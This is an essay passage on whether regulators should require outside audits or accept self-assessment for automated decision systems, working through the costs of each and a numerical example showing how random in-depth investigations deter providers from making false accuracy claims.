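The strongest argument for mandatory outside checks is that a provider can believe its own figures and still be wrong, as Epic may have been about its sepsis model. Claimants, job applicants and others harmed by such a mistake usually can't choose another system or commission an audit. Voluntary schemes also tend to attract providers that expect to do well.

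Supporters of self-assessment can point to cost, speed and the shortage of competent assessors. If the EU required a notified body for every listed system, providers might wait months for an assessment, and assessors might rush the work. Every significant update could face the same wait. Supporters can also point to New York, where a legal requirement for audits produced very few that the public could find.

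That experience mainly shows that a duty is weak if the regulated party can decide privately that it doesn't apply, not that audits are useless. A better version would require every employer that uses hiring software to register it and state whether the law covers it, and why. The city could then inspect a sample of the employers that claim to be exempt.

How a regulator should spend limited money depends on whether false claims are honest mistakes or deliberate deception. Suppose the providers of 200 out of 1,000 systems make false claims about accuracy. For the same money, the regulator can have assessors spend a day on each system's documents or investigate 100 randomly chosen systems in depth. The document reviews catch 20% of honest mistakes but no deliberate deception, while the in-depth investigations catch 95% of both in the systems they cover.

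| Cause of the 200 false claims | A day on every system | In-depth investigation of a random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | Finds 40 | Finds about 19 |
| Deliberate deception | Finds none | Finds about 19, and each deceiver faces a 9.5% chance of detection |

If the penalty is 20 times the gain, a 9.5% chance of detection is enough to make deception unprofitable, so random investigations could deter many false claims that they would not have detected. They do much less about honest mistakes, because penalties don't deter those. Nobody seems to know how many false claims about automated decisions come from deception and how many from honest mistakes. A regulator could start by investigating a random sample of claims in depth, which would also show how common each cause is.

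The EU Cybersecurity Act already uses risk to determine who must carry out an assessment, and an agency or legislature could do the same for automated decisions. Self-assessment with random checks would be reasonable for software that sorts letters or schedules appointments. The provider's own figure should not be enough for software that can stop someone's income, even when assessors are scarce, because an agency that can't find one can still have a caseworker confirm the facts before any payment stops.
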